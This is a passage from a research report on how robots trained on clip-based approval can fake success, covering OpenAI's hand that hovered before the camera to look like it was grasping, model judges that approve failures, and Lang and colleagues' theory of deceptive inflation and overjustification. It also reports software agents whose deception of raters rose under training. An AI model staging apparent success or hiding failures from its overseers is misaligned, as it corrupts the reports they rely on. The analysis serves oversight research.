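For the last group, the simulation runs for another five seconds after the task is marked complete, with the robot held still. This catches objects that fall late. Some of these cases are also false successes, because the goal is no longer met. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested four policies and found that completed tasks often involved a violation, and that different policies failed at different stages. The clearance checks come closer to measuring near-misses than most of these benchmarks do, but they cover objects, not people. A camera would show many of the other violations, including the falling bottle, if it pointed the right way and kept recording long enough.

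Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, provide some evidence that people do notice collisions and mishandled objects in video. They studied policies on BEHAVIOR-1K, a household benchmark whose score depends only on the final state of the target objects, so a robot can drop a chopping board without losing points. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning policy from a 2025 competition to find out why it failed. They found frequent collisions and badly handled objects, which the official score ignores. The experts were looking for errors, and they had no force readings to compare with, so the study doesn't show what they missed.

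*OopsieVerse* (Fan et al., 2026) describes a simulator that calculates mechanical, thermal and fluid damage from contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids. Each object has a health score from 0 to 100, and an execution counts as safe only if every object stays above 95. This score reflects what a supervisor cares about better than a force limit does, because a glass and a frying pan can respond differently to the same push. However, somebody has to set the damage parameters for each object by hand, and the score's accuracy depends on those settings.

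### How well people judge force from video

All these studies compare a success score with a fuller record of what happened, and they show that the score leaves out harm. They don't establish that a person watching would have missed that harm, and a person would probably have noticed the dropped boards and toppled bottles.

Surgical robotics is the most likely place to find a direct test, because many surgeons operate through a camera and feel little or nothing of the tissue. *Vision-based estimation of manipulation forces by deep learning of laparoscopic surgical images* cites a finding that most organ injuries caused by trainees came from too much force.

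In the closest experiment, reported in *Task Dynamics of Prior Training Influence Visual Force Estimation Ability During Teleoperation* (2020), Chua and Okamura taught 33 novices to stretch silicone to set forces. Some learned by hand, some through a robot with force feedback, and some through a robot without it. When the task went beyond the forces they had practised, the hand-trained group made larger errors than the others, although they did better at pressing lightly on the material. Knowing how something feels in the hand therefore didn't reliably transfer to judging it through a robot. If this holds more widely, a supervisor's everyday experience of handling glasses may be a poor guide to a robot's grip.

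Experience with the robot itself seems to help. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* describes a test in which 25 surgeons judged membranes without touch. Among the experts, 67 per cent correctly identified which quarter of a membrane held a metal clip, compared with 37 per cent of the others. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the less experienced surgeons did only a little better than chance, and a third of the experts were still wrong. However, the test measured how well surgeons could find an object, and only indirectly how well they could judge force.

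Other evidence comes from people working without a sense of touch. *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* reports that people with anaesthetised hands could still hold objects, but gripped harder. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a study in which surgeons used a robot to draw a circle on paper with as little force as possible. When vibration signalled the force, their median maximum force fell from 6.43 to 3.57 N. Presumably they had been pressing harder than they realised, but the vibration may also have reminded them to be gentle, so the result doesn't show how well they could judge force by sight.

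A related trial with novices, *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, illustrates how visual clues to contact and force depend on the scene. The pencil's shadow showed when it touched the paper, and the notepad visibly gave way under pressure. Both clues would disappear if there were no shadow and the paper lay on a steel plate.

People nevertheless routinely rate force from video. At a 2019 urology meeting, according to UroToday's *AUA 2019* (2019), the audience watched a one-minute surgical clip and scored the surgeon's "force sensitivity" from 1 to 5. These scores may well track how gentle the surgeon looked, but the session had no force measurements to check whether they also tracked the force applied.

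Computers may extract more from the same images than people can. Wang and Rodriguez trained vision models to estimate, from surgical video, the force used to pull tissue aside, and they consider the results promising. But tissue stretches when pulled, so the video contains plenty of evidence of force. Their success wouldn't carry over to a rigid glass, which hardly changes shape before it cracks.

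Direct tests are few, and in most of them the participants handled the instrument themselves. They knew what they had told it to do, unlike a supervisor who receives a clip. Researchers could easily run the missing experiment with SafeVLA-Bench's recordings, which include the simulator's forces, by showing raters the clips and asking which executions exceeded 200 N. If the physics above is right, raters would catch many of the fast impacts but do little better than chance on slow pushes against rigid furniture.

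## Tasks that look finished but are not

A robot that presses too hard on a cabinet may still finish its task. A supervisor can also approve an attempt in which the robot achieved nothing, because the result looks right from the camera's angle.

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case. OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, and they report that this dealt with the problem.

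The post gives no figures for how many training runs went this way, how often the pose fooled the evaluators, or how many real grasps the robot managed before and after the white lines were added. DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), doesn't mention the grasping robot. Its example of a system gaming its reward is a Pong player that kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing a point. The grasping failure came from wrong human judgements, whereas the Pong failure occurred because people had stopped giving feedback early in training and the reward model then overestimated behaviour that nobody had judged.

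*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, attributes the failure to the single camera angle. This explanation is plausible, but the account relies on OpenAI's post and adds no measurements. The case is therefore a first-hand anecdote, which is good evidence that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

It isn't hard to see how training could find this pose without the policy having any concept of a camera or a rater. To grasp an object, a hand has to reach the right place along all three axes. To look as if it is grasping, it only has to line up with the object in the image, somewhere in front of it. Suppose the hand moves at random in a 40 cm cube with the object in the middle, "the right place" means a 1 cm band on each axis, and perspective is negligible. The chances of a grasping position and of a merely convincing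 one are then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64{,}000} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3{,}200}.$$

The robot would reach a position that looks like a grasp by chance about 20 times as often as it would actually grasp the object. If raters prefer clips of that position, training will reinforce it before the robot has had much practice at real grasps.

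It is unclear whether the missing grasp was unobservable or only hard to see. A hand well in front of an object looks slightly too large, and a careful rater might have noticed. But the white lines changed the scene, so their success doesn't prove that the original clips held enough evidence. Clip length may also have mattered, since Christiano and colleagues showed people only a second or two at a time. A hand in front of an object can't lift it, so a clip that showed the robot trying to lift the object would probably have exposed the failure from the same camera.

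### Staged success and honest misses

The grasping robot is an example of staged success. The sensors work and the picture is accurate, but in training the policy has learned poses that make a viewer wrongly think it succeeded. Blocking the camera or falsifying its recording would be a different problem.

A robot can appear to grasp a cup when its fingers have closed on empty air a few centimetres in front of it. A viewer can't tell from one clip whether the robot aimed badly or repeated a habit that earlier approval had reinforced. To find out, an engineer has to look at many executions and at how they changed during training.

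The positions of the robot hand's misses can help show whether the raters' approval taught it to stop in the camera's line of sight. If accidental misses scatter evenly around the object in the horizontal plane, only one in twelve will stop within 15 degrees of the camera's direction. If half of the misses stop there, something other than chance is moving the hand toward the camera's line of sight. The cause might only be that the robot always reaches from that side, so the engineer should also move the raters' camera and train again. If the cluster moves with the camera, approval very likely caused it. OpenAI doesn't report a test of this kind.

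Another clue is a growing gap between a judge's estimate of success and the robot's actual success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which presents a video-language model for rewarding robots, compares the two for several model judges. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, failed training mostly produced policies that the judge rated highly but that rarely succeeded. SOLE-R1's failures more often scored low on both measures, because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. SOLE-R1's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the pattern is what one would expect from staged success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) similarly describes how mistaken rewards can draw a policy towards states that the model scores highly and away from completing the task.

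The judging errors that such a policy can exploit are fairly simple. *SOLE-R1* found that the judges missed brief events, misread objects in incomplete views, and gave moderate progress scores when things were merely close together or well aligned. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tests that last weakness with 20 pictures from a tap-opening task, ten showing a success and ten showing the arm in nearly the same pose with the tap untouched. Reference pictures of the starting scene and of a real success substantially improved the model's accuracy. The test is very small, but it suggests that the images contained the evidence and the model needed something to compare them with.

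Similar errors appear on physical robots. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed. It also gave full marks when the robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it on the towel as instructed. Another attempt, in which the robot did open the drawer, received two points out of five. *RoboReward* says humans can easily catch these mistakes. The failure to open the drawer looks accidental, but a policy trained on such scores would get no extra reward for opening it.

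### How much evidence a false success leaves

Engineers who clean up training data often start from executions that passed the robot's own check. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked how many of the false successes among such executions a detector could find from the robot's joint data and how many from a camera.

In the study, a pair of simulated robot arms performed two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly at random, varied their friction, and let a scripted controller run to the end, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. A crude check based on proprioception flagged attempts as successes, and privileged state from the simulator provided the true outcomes. Bedi kept 500 flagged successes for each task, trained two detectors, and tested them on 150 unseen episodes.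 One detector used 39 statistics about joint velocities, while the other used only three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area.

| | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| False successes among 500 flagged | 238 | 159 |
| Share caught from joint data | 97% | 65% |
| Share caught from the final image | 99% | 94% |

In cube transfer, the two detectors performed almost equally. The reported rates imply that the test set held 71 false successes, of which the camera caught one more than the joint detector. Bedi explains that these failures changed the load on the arm, which altered its motion. In peg insertion, the camera caught about 45 of 48 false successes and the joint detector about 31. The joint detector also rejected 19 per cent of the real insertions, compared with 1 per cent for the camera. If the same rates held for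 all 500 flagged insertions, 17 per cent of the supposed successes would still be false after filtering by joint data, compared with about 3 per cent after filtering by the final image.

Bedi argues that even these joint results are too optimistic. In the first part of the cube task, the average velocity feature was 0.8608 for false successes and 0.8598 for true ones. The detector could use this difference of 0.001 because the simulator added no sensor noise and the values within each group barely varied. A standard way to express such a gap is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Here $d$ was 0.99, which implies a spread of about 0.001. If noise added an independent spread of 0.01 to the feature, the result would be

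$$d = \frac{0.001}{\sqrt{0.001^2 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.1,$$

and the two groups would overlap almost completely. In the next part of the task the gap was about seven times as large, so noise might not erase every clue.

The scripted controller also inflates the insertion result. It steers towards the peg's true position, so its movements partly reflect how far Bedi had displaced the peg, which is related to whether the insertion works. A learned policy's movements might not reflect the displacement in the same way. Bedi used a single random seed, and the failures fell into only one or two types per task.

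The camera result has two limits. The final image came from a clean simulation, where software could pick out the object by its colour. More importantly, the study used a scripted controller, which can't learn from approval, so every false success was accidental. Checking the final image caught 94 per cent of those false successes, but it may catch far fewer once a policy has trained on rewards based on that image.

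### Whether judges lean towards success

A robot could fake success more easily if its judge tended to approve unclear cases. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 vision-language models whether each had succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The rest were deliberate, constructed after the recording, or of undocumented origin.

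The study measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a model detects and the share of successes it correctly identifies, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The study didn't test the strongest current models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its results may understate what the best available model can do.

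Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge is more prone to approve failures or to reject successes, which matters a good deal for training. Two judges can both score 0.77 on a policy that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. If the first catches 70 per cent of failures and recognises 84 per cent of successes, 45 per cent of the executions it approves are failures. If the second catches 84 per cent of failures and recognises 70 per cent of successes, the figure is 35 per cent.

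Navasardyan and colleagues report that models systematically lean towards judging a task successful when the evidence is ambiguous. The support for this is limited, because they reviewed recordings and written reasoning by hand, mostly for one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, without a fixed protocol. They warn that nothing in that part of the analysis is statistically supported. In one example, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model describes the apple as clearly inside it. In another, the model counts a bolt as inserted after the robot has carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. More reasoning didn't obviously help, since Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

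Some of the counted results in FailBench are consistent with models tending to judge attempts successful. On 30 scripted kitchen failures, seven of the 13 models approved more than half, and RoboReward-8B approved all of them. But that set contains no successes, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 40 per cent of the failures in its first run and 57 per cent in its second. Two other models tended strongly towards rejection. RoboFAC-7B, for example, marked 28 of 30 real successes from one source as failures. It is therefore reasonable to worry that particular judges approve too readily, but FailBench doesn't establish this for model judges in general.

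In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate video of a robot carrying out an instruction, using two existing video reward models to score the clips. The failures that scored highly included clips in which blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical defects, clips with almost no movement, clips with simplified backgrounds, and clips that broke physical laws. The hidden defects resemble the 2017 hand example, although a generated clip does not record a real scene.

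These cases are weaker evidence of staging than they appear. One clip with concealed defects scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality but only 0.35 for matching the instruction. The rewards also mostly stayed within a narrow range during training. Li and colleagues found weaknesses that a policy could exploit, but they didn't show a policy getting steadily better at exploiting them.

Li and colleagues tested judges more directly in a separate test, which includes 60 clips that automatic labels mark as failures or as impossible to judge. Both video reward models gave all 60 a positive score, though one uses scales that start at 1, so its positive scores may mean little. Two general-purpose models, asked directly for a score, gave positive rewards to 50 and 57 of the clips. Li and colleagues then built a longer checking procedure, with a final rule that gives no credit for an established failure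 or for essential content that nobody can verify. Adding that rule cut the mistaken rewards from 48 to 0 with one model and from 51 to 3 with the other. But they developed the procedure on the same clips, so it may do less well on new ones.

Researchers have mostly measured how well human judges agree with each other. *PROVE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate mobile robots in simulation, gave annotators the final frames from several viewpoints and a full replay for ambiguous cases. A second annotator agreed with the first on 95.4 per cent of 1,000 executions. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for video models of robots, had two people look for failures in each of 914 clips. Their agreement was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

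Even when observers agree closely that a robot succeeded, it may only have appeared to. Two people watching OpenAI's robot from its one camera might have agreed perfectly that it was grasping the object when it wasn't. Neither *PROVE* nor *RoboGaze* compared viewpoints, and no published experiment appears to have shown people the same robot attempts from different angles and compared their errors.

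### What a second view would expose

A second camera can reveal some of what the first misses. If a hand stops a distance $d$ in front of an object along the first camera's line of sight, a second camera at an angle $\theta$ to the first shows a sideways gap of roughly $d\sin\theta$. At 640 pixels per metre, a 5 cm gap covers 32 pixels when the cameras are 90 degrees apart, but fewer than six when they are 10 degrees apart. A well-placed second camera would therefore expose the hovering hand, a cup beside the shelf, or a peg that has missed its socket altogether.

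If raters check a grasp from two camera views before approving it, the robot's pose has to look right in both. The two lines of sight cross at the object, so a hand hovering well in front of it no longer passes. The easiest convincing pose may now be a hand around the object with its fingers a millimetre short of contact, a gap smaller than one pixel even from the best angle. Another camera at the same resolution won't help much, but asking the robot to lift the object will show whether it is holding it.

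Contact and insertion depth remain difficult to judge for similar reasons. The walls of a socket can hide the end of a peg from every outside camera, and a connector can look fully seated without having clicked into place. In FailBench, the models had three views of a set of precision assembly tasks, including one from the robot's wrist, and none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the small parts and unfamiliar task board may also have lowered the scores. The models did much better on picking, placing and pushing tasks from another source that also had three views, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.84. This isn't a controlled test of viewpoint, but it suggests that what the judge has to see matters more than the number of cameras.

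A second view also doesn't help if the judge doesn't use it. In one FailBench attempt, a robot's jaws never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes appear to be in the gripper from the first camera, but the other two show them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". Cropping the images may help a judge like this. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the part of the picture that would show whether the attempt succeeded, then cropped the images from fixed cameras to that part. The model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping adds no information, so the improvement must have come from evidence already in the original frames.

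## What the theory of partial observation predicts for a robot

When no frame contains the evidence, cropping can't help, so the judge has to estimate what happened. Training then reinforces whatever looks good under that estimate. Lang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this situation with software assistants in mind. Their theory also applies to a robot that earns approval from clips, though some of its assumptions fit robots badly.

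### A fast grip and a slow one

Suppose a robot can move a glass to a shelf quickly or slowly. An intact glass on the shelf is worth 10 points to the supervisor, and a glass with an invisible crack is worth −5. Slow handling costs 3 points in lost time but never cracks the glass, so its true return is 7. Fast handling cracks 40 per cent of the glasses, so its true return averages

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4.$$

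The supervisor sees only clips and doesn't know the crack rate. Write $B(s' \mid o)$ for the supervisor's belief, the probability they give to a course of events $s'$ after seeing the observation $o$, and $G(s')$ for the true return of $s'$. The apparent return of an execution $s$ is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Suppose this supervisor is certain that slow handling causes no cracks and believes that every clip of fast handling has a 10 per cent chance of hiding one. The supervisor then scores slow handling at 7 and fast handling at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 8.5$, whether or not the glass in the fast clip has cracked.

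Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between clips with the probabilities given by Christiano and colleagues' formula, but with apparent returns as its inputs. The fast clip's apparent return is 1.5 points higher, so the supervisor prefers it in about 82 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary approval training treats those choices as if they reflected the true returns and shifts the policy towards fast handling. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent return exactly, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy scores highest. In this example, a small number of comparisons would probably be enough to reveal the preference for the fast clip, because the supervisor chooses it so often.

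If the supervisor thinks the probability of a crack is $p$, they value fast handling at $10 - 15p$, which falls to 7 when $p$ reaches 20 per cent. Above that level, approval training leads the robot to use the slow grip. The supervisor doesn't have to know the real crack rate, because an estimate of 25 per cent, though far too low, still leads to the right grip.

The 20 per cent is the 3 points lost by going slowly divided by the 15 points lost to a crack. Training selects the wrong grip when this ratio is above the crack rate the supervisor suspects and below the real one. If cracking an heirloom would lose 150 points, the ratio is 2 per cent, so even the 10 per cent that the trusting supervisor suspects is high enough for training to select the safer grip.

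Lang and colleagues tested switch points of this kind in two small simulations of software installation. In one, the user dislikes a hidden failure by $r$ points more than a reported one, and the assistant should stop hiding error messages once the user's suspicion passes $5/(5+r)$, which is 50 per cent when $r = 5$. The trained assistants switched exactly where the formula predicts, and in the other simulation they did so in all but four settings. But the user was also simulated and followed the assumed belief and choice rule, so the simulations tested the calculation, not how people judge.

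### Deceptive inflation

The trusting supervisor misjudges every fast clip, in one direction or the other. Lang and colleagues measure the two kinds of mistake separately:

$$E^+(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\bigr), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\bigr).$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. A cracked glass looks like 8.5 and is worth −5, an overestimate of 13.5. An intact one looks like 8.5 and is worth 10, an underestimate of 1.5. Averaged over all fast executions, the errors are

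$$\bar E^+ = 0.4 \times 13.5 = 5.4, \qquad \bar E^- = 0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9.$$

Slow handling has no error of either kind. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than those of the truly best policy. Fast handling meets both conditions, because its average overestimation error is 5.4, compared with 0 for slow handling, and its average apparent return is 8.5, compared with 7.

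Behaviour can be "deceptive" under this definition without any intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, who helped develop the definition, told Filan (2024) in the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that it deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the robot. A habit that the robot learned by trial and error therefore counts if it raises approval through false beliefs. Strictly, so does a fast grip that an engineer wrote by hand, without any feedback. Emmons thinks the definition matches the everyday meaning of deception best when the policy came out of an optimisation process, because that process would have favoured the misleading behaviour.

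The comparison with the best policy also needs justification, because a robot that stands still leaves people knowing less than one that reads them the phone book, yet nobody would call standing still deceptive. Emmons answers that measuring errors in the return limits the definition to things the supervisor cares about, and that the best policy is a sensible benchmark because it gets the task done.

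Overestimation alone is therefore not a failure. If fast handling cracked only 15 per cent of the glasses, it would be the right choice, with a true return of 7.75, even though the supervisor would still see a return of 8.5. The best policy might even withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an assistant helping a person pursue her own goals may have reason to suppress information if she makes more mistakes when she has all of it.

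### A sceptical supervisor

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. A sceptic might suspect a crack in 60 per cent of fast clips and 30 per cent of slow ones. Lang and colleagues allow beliefs only about events that can happen, so suppose from here on that slow handling cracks one glass in a million, which changes its true return by far less than a thousandth of a point.

The robot can now also turn the glass in front of the camera, which reveals any crack and deducts another 2 points. It has to pick a complete routine before it starts.

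| Routine | True return | As the trusting supervisor sees it | As the sceptic sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Slow | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Fast, then turn the glass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow, then turn the glass | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To win the sceptic's approval, the robot handles the glass slowly and then turns it. The glass would have been fine without the turn, so the robot gives up 2 points of true return to reassure the sceptic. This is overjustification, which occurs when a policy has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the best policy. Here the underestimation error falls from 4.5 to 0 and the true return falls from 7 to 5.

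Emmons illustrates this with a child who carries a broom through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that the child is cleaning. Filan compares it to costly signalling in economics, where people take on a cost to demonstrate a quality they have. Emmons points out that in economics the sender bears the cost. Here the supervisor bears it, because the robot is trained to maximize the apparent return, which goes up when it turns the glass.

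Filan also suggests that someone who is designing the next version of a system, and worries about what the current one is doing, may welcome this behaviour. The definition counts only how the turn affects the outcome for this one glass, and leaves out what people learn from it. If nobody yet knows how often slow handling cracks a glass, a few hundred turns might be well worth 2 points each. Once the sceptic has seen that none of those glasses is cracked, the 30 per cent suspicion should fall, and so should the reward for turning the glass.

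### Why at least one of the two has to occur

Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy. Each state must produce exactly one observation. Training must have unlimited comparisons and must find a policy with the highest possible apparent return. That policy must not be truly optimal, and the optimal policy it is compared with must not also have the highest apparent return.

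The proof is short. For a policy $\pi$, write $J(\pi)$ for the average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for the average apparent return. In any single execution, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over executions gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

When the policy that approval training finds replaces the truly best policy, the apparent return rises and the true return falls, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow by the same amount, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. The changes in return already meet the other condition in each definition, which is a higher apparent return for deceptive inflation and a lower true return for overjustification.

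With the trusting supervisor, going from slow to fast raises the apparent return by 1.5 and lowers the true return by 3. Overestimation rises by 5.4 and underestimation by 0.9, so the gap between apparent and true return grows by 4.5. With the sceptical supervisor, adding the turn raises the apparent return by 2.5 and lowers the true return by 2. The gap again grows by 4.5, entirely because the underestimation disappears.

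The condition about the optimal policy excludes ties. If the supervisor's suspicion of fast clips is exactly 20 per cent, fast and slow handling both appear to be worth 7, and training may produce either. A fast policy would still crack 40 per cent of the glasses and the supervisor would still overestimate it, but it wouldn't count as deceptive inflation because it wouldn't look better than the slow policy.

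Real training rarely finds the best possible policy by any measure, but the central step of the proof works for any two policies. If this month's policy has a higher apparent return than last month's but a lower true return, then it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to last month's policy. An engineer could apply this to two checkpoints of the same robot if they could measure the true return, for example by inspecting a sample of the glasses. The choice of reference policy matters, though. Fast handling has a higher true return than a policy that drops every glass, so the result doesn't apply to that comparison.

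The theorem mainly sorts failures into two kinds. It doesn't predict which kind a given robot will show or how much damage will result. Its practical importance depends mostly on the premise that the policy with the highest apparent return differs from the truly best one. Whether that premise holds depends on facts about grips, glasses and supervisors that can't be derived from a theorem.

Some evidence from trained software agents points in the direction the theory predicts. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three of its tasks, and attributes this to useful actions that raters couldn't see. However, the pretrained models already deceived in two of the tasks, and none of the agents controlled a robot.

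### What more labels cannot settle

An engineer who knows that the supervisor sees only clips, and knows exactly what the supervisor believes, can avoid some of these failures with training that takes those beliefs into account. But Lang and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the beliefs may not be enough to determine what the supervisor values.

In the glass example, no fast clip without a turn ever reveals a crack. All the feedback on such clips therefore depends on one number, the supervisor's average over the two possibilities:

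$$0.9\, v_{\text{intact}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{cracked}} = 8.5.$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. With the value of slow handling fixed at 7, each row of the table fits every comparison the supervisor could make between a fast clip and a slow one.

| Value of an intact fast placement | Value of a cracked fast placement | Real average for fast handling under these values | Best grip under these values |
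|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 4 | Slow |
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Fast |
| 7 | 22 | 13 | Fast |

The top row contains the supervisor's actual values. In the middle row, cracks don't matter. In the bottom row, a cracked glass is worth three times as much as an intact one, so a robot acting on these values would try to crack more glasses. A million more labels on fast and slow clips would make the estimate of 8.5 more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three rows.

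Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. A change to the true returns belongs to it if the change averages to zero under the supervisor's beliefs for every observation, and if some reward on individual states could produce it. Going from the top row to the middle one subtracts 1.5 from intact placements and adds 13.5 to cracked ones, so the average change is $0.9 \times (-1.5) + 0.1 \times 13.5 = 0$.

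A different kind of clip can sometimes remove the ambiguity. The middle row implies that slow handling lowers the score by only 1.5 points, because an intact glass is worth 8.5 after fast handling and 7 after slow. The engineer could show the supervisor fast and slow clips of a steel cup, which can't crack. If delay matters equally for cups and glasses, these comparisons would show that slow handling really subtracts 3 points. Fast handling of the glass scores only 1.5 points higher than slow, so the supervisor's suspicion of a crack must account for the other 1.5. If the supervisor thinks a crack is 10 per cent likely, a crack must subtract 15 points, which is the correct value.

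*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a general condition for removing this ambiguity. It describes an execution by its features, such as "glass intact" or "took a long time", and the supervisor's belief by how strongly each feature seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible execution are a weighted sum of the supervisor's beliefs about various observations. The steel cup helps because it adds a belief in "slow" without any suspicion of "cracked".

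The inference is accurate only if the engineer's estimate of the supervisor's suspicion is accurate. An engineer who put it at 5 per cent would conclude that a crack carries a penalty of 30 points, twice the real figure.

### How well the assumptions fit a robot

Real recordings are noisy, so the same state can produce different observations. Lang and colleagues note that their derivation of what training learns, which assumes one observation per state, breaks down in that case. Suppose half the cracks are visible in the clip. Then 20 per cent of fast clips show a crack and look like −5, while the rest still look like 8.5, for an average of 5.8. Slow handling, at 7, now has the higher apparent return. But the supervisor still prefers the fast clip in about 65 per cent of comparisons, because a disastrous clip loses one comparison, the same as a slightly worse clip would. If the reward model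 receives joint readings but not the picture, it can't distinguish fast clips that show a crack from those that don't. It will fit the 65 per cent by giving them all a return of about 7.6, and will therefore favour the fast grip.

This problem goes away if the reward model receives the same recording as the supervisor. It can then score the clips with visible cracks at −5 and the others at 8.5, and the average is correct. The visual reward models now common in robotics are closer to this arrangement.

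The theory also assumes that the supervisor has a belief about the whole course of events. People don't form such beliefs, so Lang and Forré work with features instead. They apply this idea to OpenAI's simulated hand, which only appeared to grasp a ball. If the rater approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training should credit the approval to grasping instead of to the pose in the clip.

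A supervisor may not think about cracks. Fast handling then scores 10, and the overestimation error rises to 6. The definitions still apply, because they need only a score for each clip, not a complete belief behind it. The steel-cup method fails, however, because when the suspicion is zero, the value of a cracked glass doesn't affect any of the supervisor's answers, so the answers can't reveal it. This is probably normal with a household robot, since few people watching a clip of a glass would think of all of the following: hairline cracks, wear on the hinge and the temperature of the pan next to it.

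In the theory, supervisors compare clips, but many real robots learn from success labels. Suppose the supervisor passes every clip that looks better than 0, and the reward also favours speed, as it does for Amin and colleagues' robot. Fast clips then pass until the supervisor's suspicion reaches two-thirds, so the robot switches to slow handling at 67 per cent, rather than at 20 per cent as it would with comparisons. At a suspicion of 50 per cent, this training would choose fast handling even though it looks worth 2.5 to the supervisor and slow handling looks worth 7. The supervisor could tell that the slow clip was better but could not record this in a success label, so the result is neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification.

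A supervisor cannot always fix the problem by answering strategically, either. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example that also applies to the glass. Suppose a gentle grip occasionally drops the glass where the supervisor can see it, while a hard grip never drops it but always leaves a hidden crack. When the gentle grip works, the two clips look the same. No pattern of answers puts the gentle grip ahead. If the supervisor rates an upright glass above a dropped one, the hard grip scores best because it never drops the glass. If the supervisor rates a dropped glass higher, dropping it on purpose scores best.

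Finally, the theory gives the policy full knowledge of the state, which many robots don't have. Return to the sceptic and let the robot decide about the turn after it has gripped the glass. If torque readings tell the robot which glasses have cracked, it can handle every glass fast and turn only the intact ones towards the camera. Those look like 8, and the cracked ones, which the robot doesn't turn, look like 1. The average is

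$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 1 = 5.2,$$

slightly better than the 5 for handling the glass slowly and always turning it. The true return is only 2.8, and the policy shows deceptive inflation and overjustification at once. A robot without that sensing can't sort the glasses, so its best option is still the slow grip with the turn. In this example the better-informed robot does more harm, although a supervisor who noticed the pattern and became more than about 63 per cent suspicious of unturned glasses would remove its advantage.

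The fair comparison for a robot that senses less is the best policy its sensors allow, not a policy that could feel a crack starting and ease off. Emmons told Filan that the team had considered letting people choose their own reference policy, but decided that a bad choice could change the meaning of the definition too much.

Limited sensing also makes it harder to learn the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must infer the state from a history of noisy readings and an imperfect model of the world. A hard grip and a gentle one can end in the same picture, so a reward model that scores only the current picture can't distinguish them, but one that also uses earlier readings might. Their bound on the learner's error has separate terms for having too few comparisons and for having a poor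 model of the world. More comparisons shrink only the first term, so a robot with a poor model of how glass breaks would keep misjudging its grips however many clips people compared.

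## How training makes unseen harms more common

Training can make a robot crack more glasses even if nothing in the robot aims to crack them or hide the cracks. If the supervisor approves clips in which a crack is out of view as readily as clips of an intact glass, both kinds of execution become more common and visible failures become rarer.

### How scores reweight a robot's behaviour

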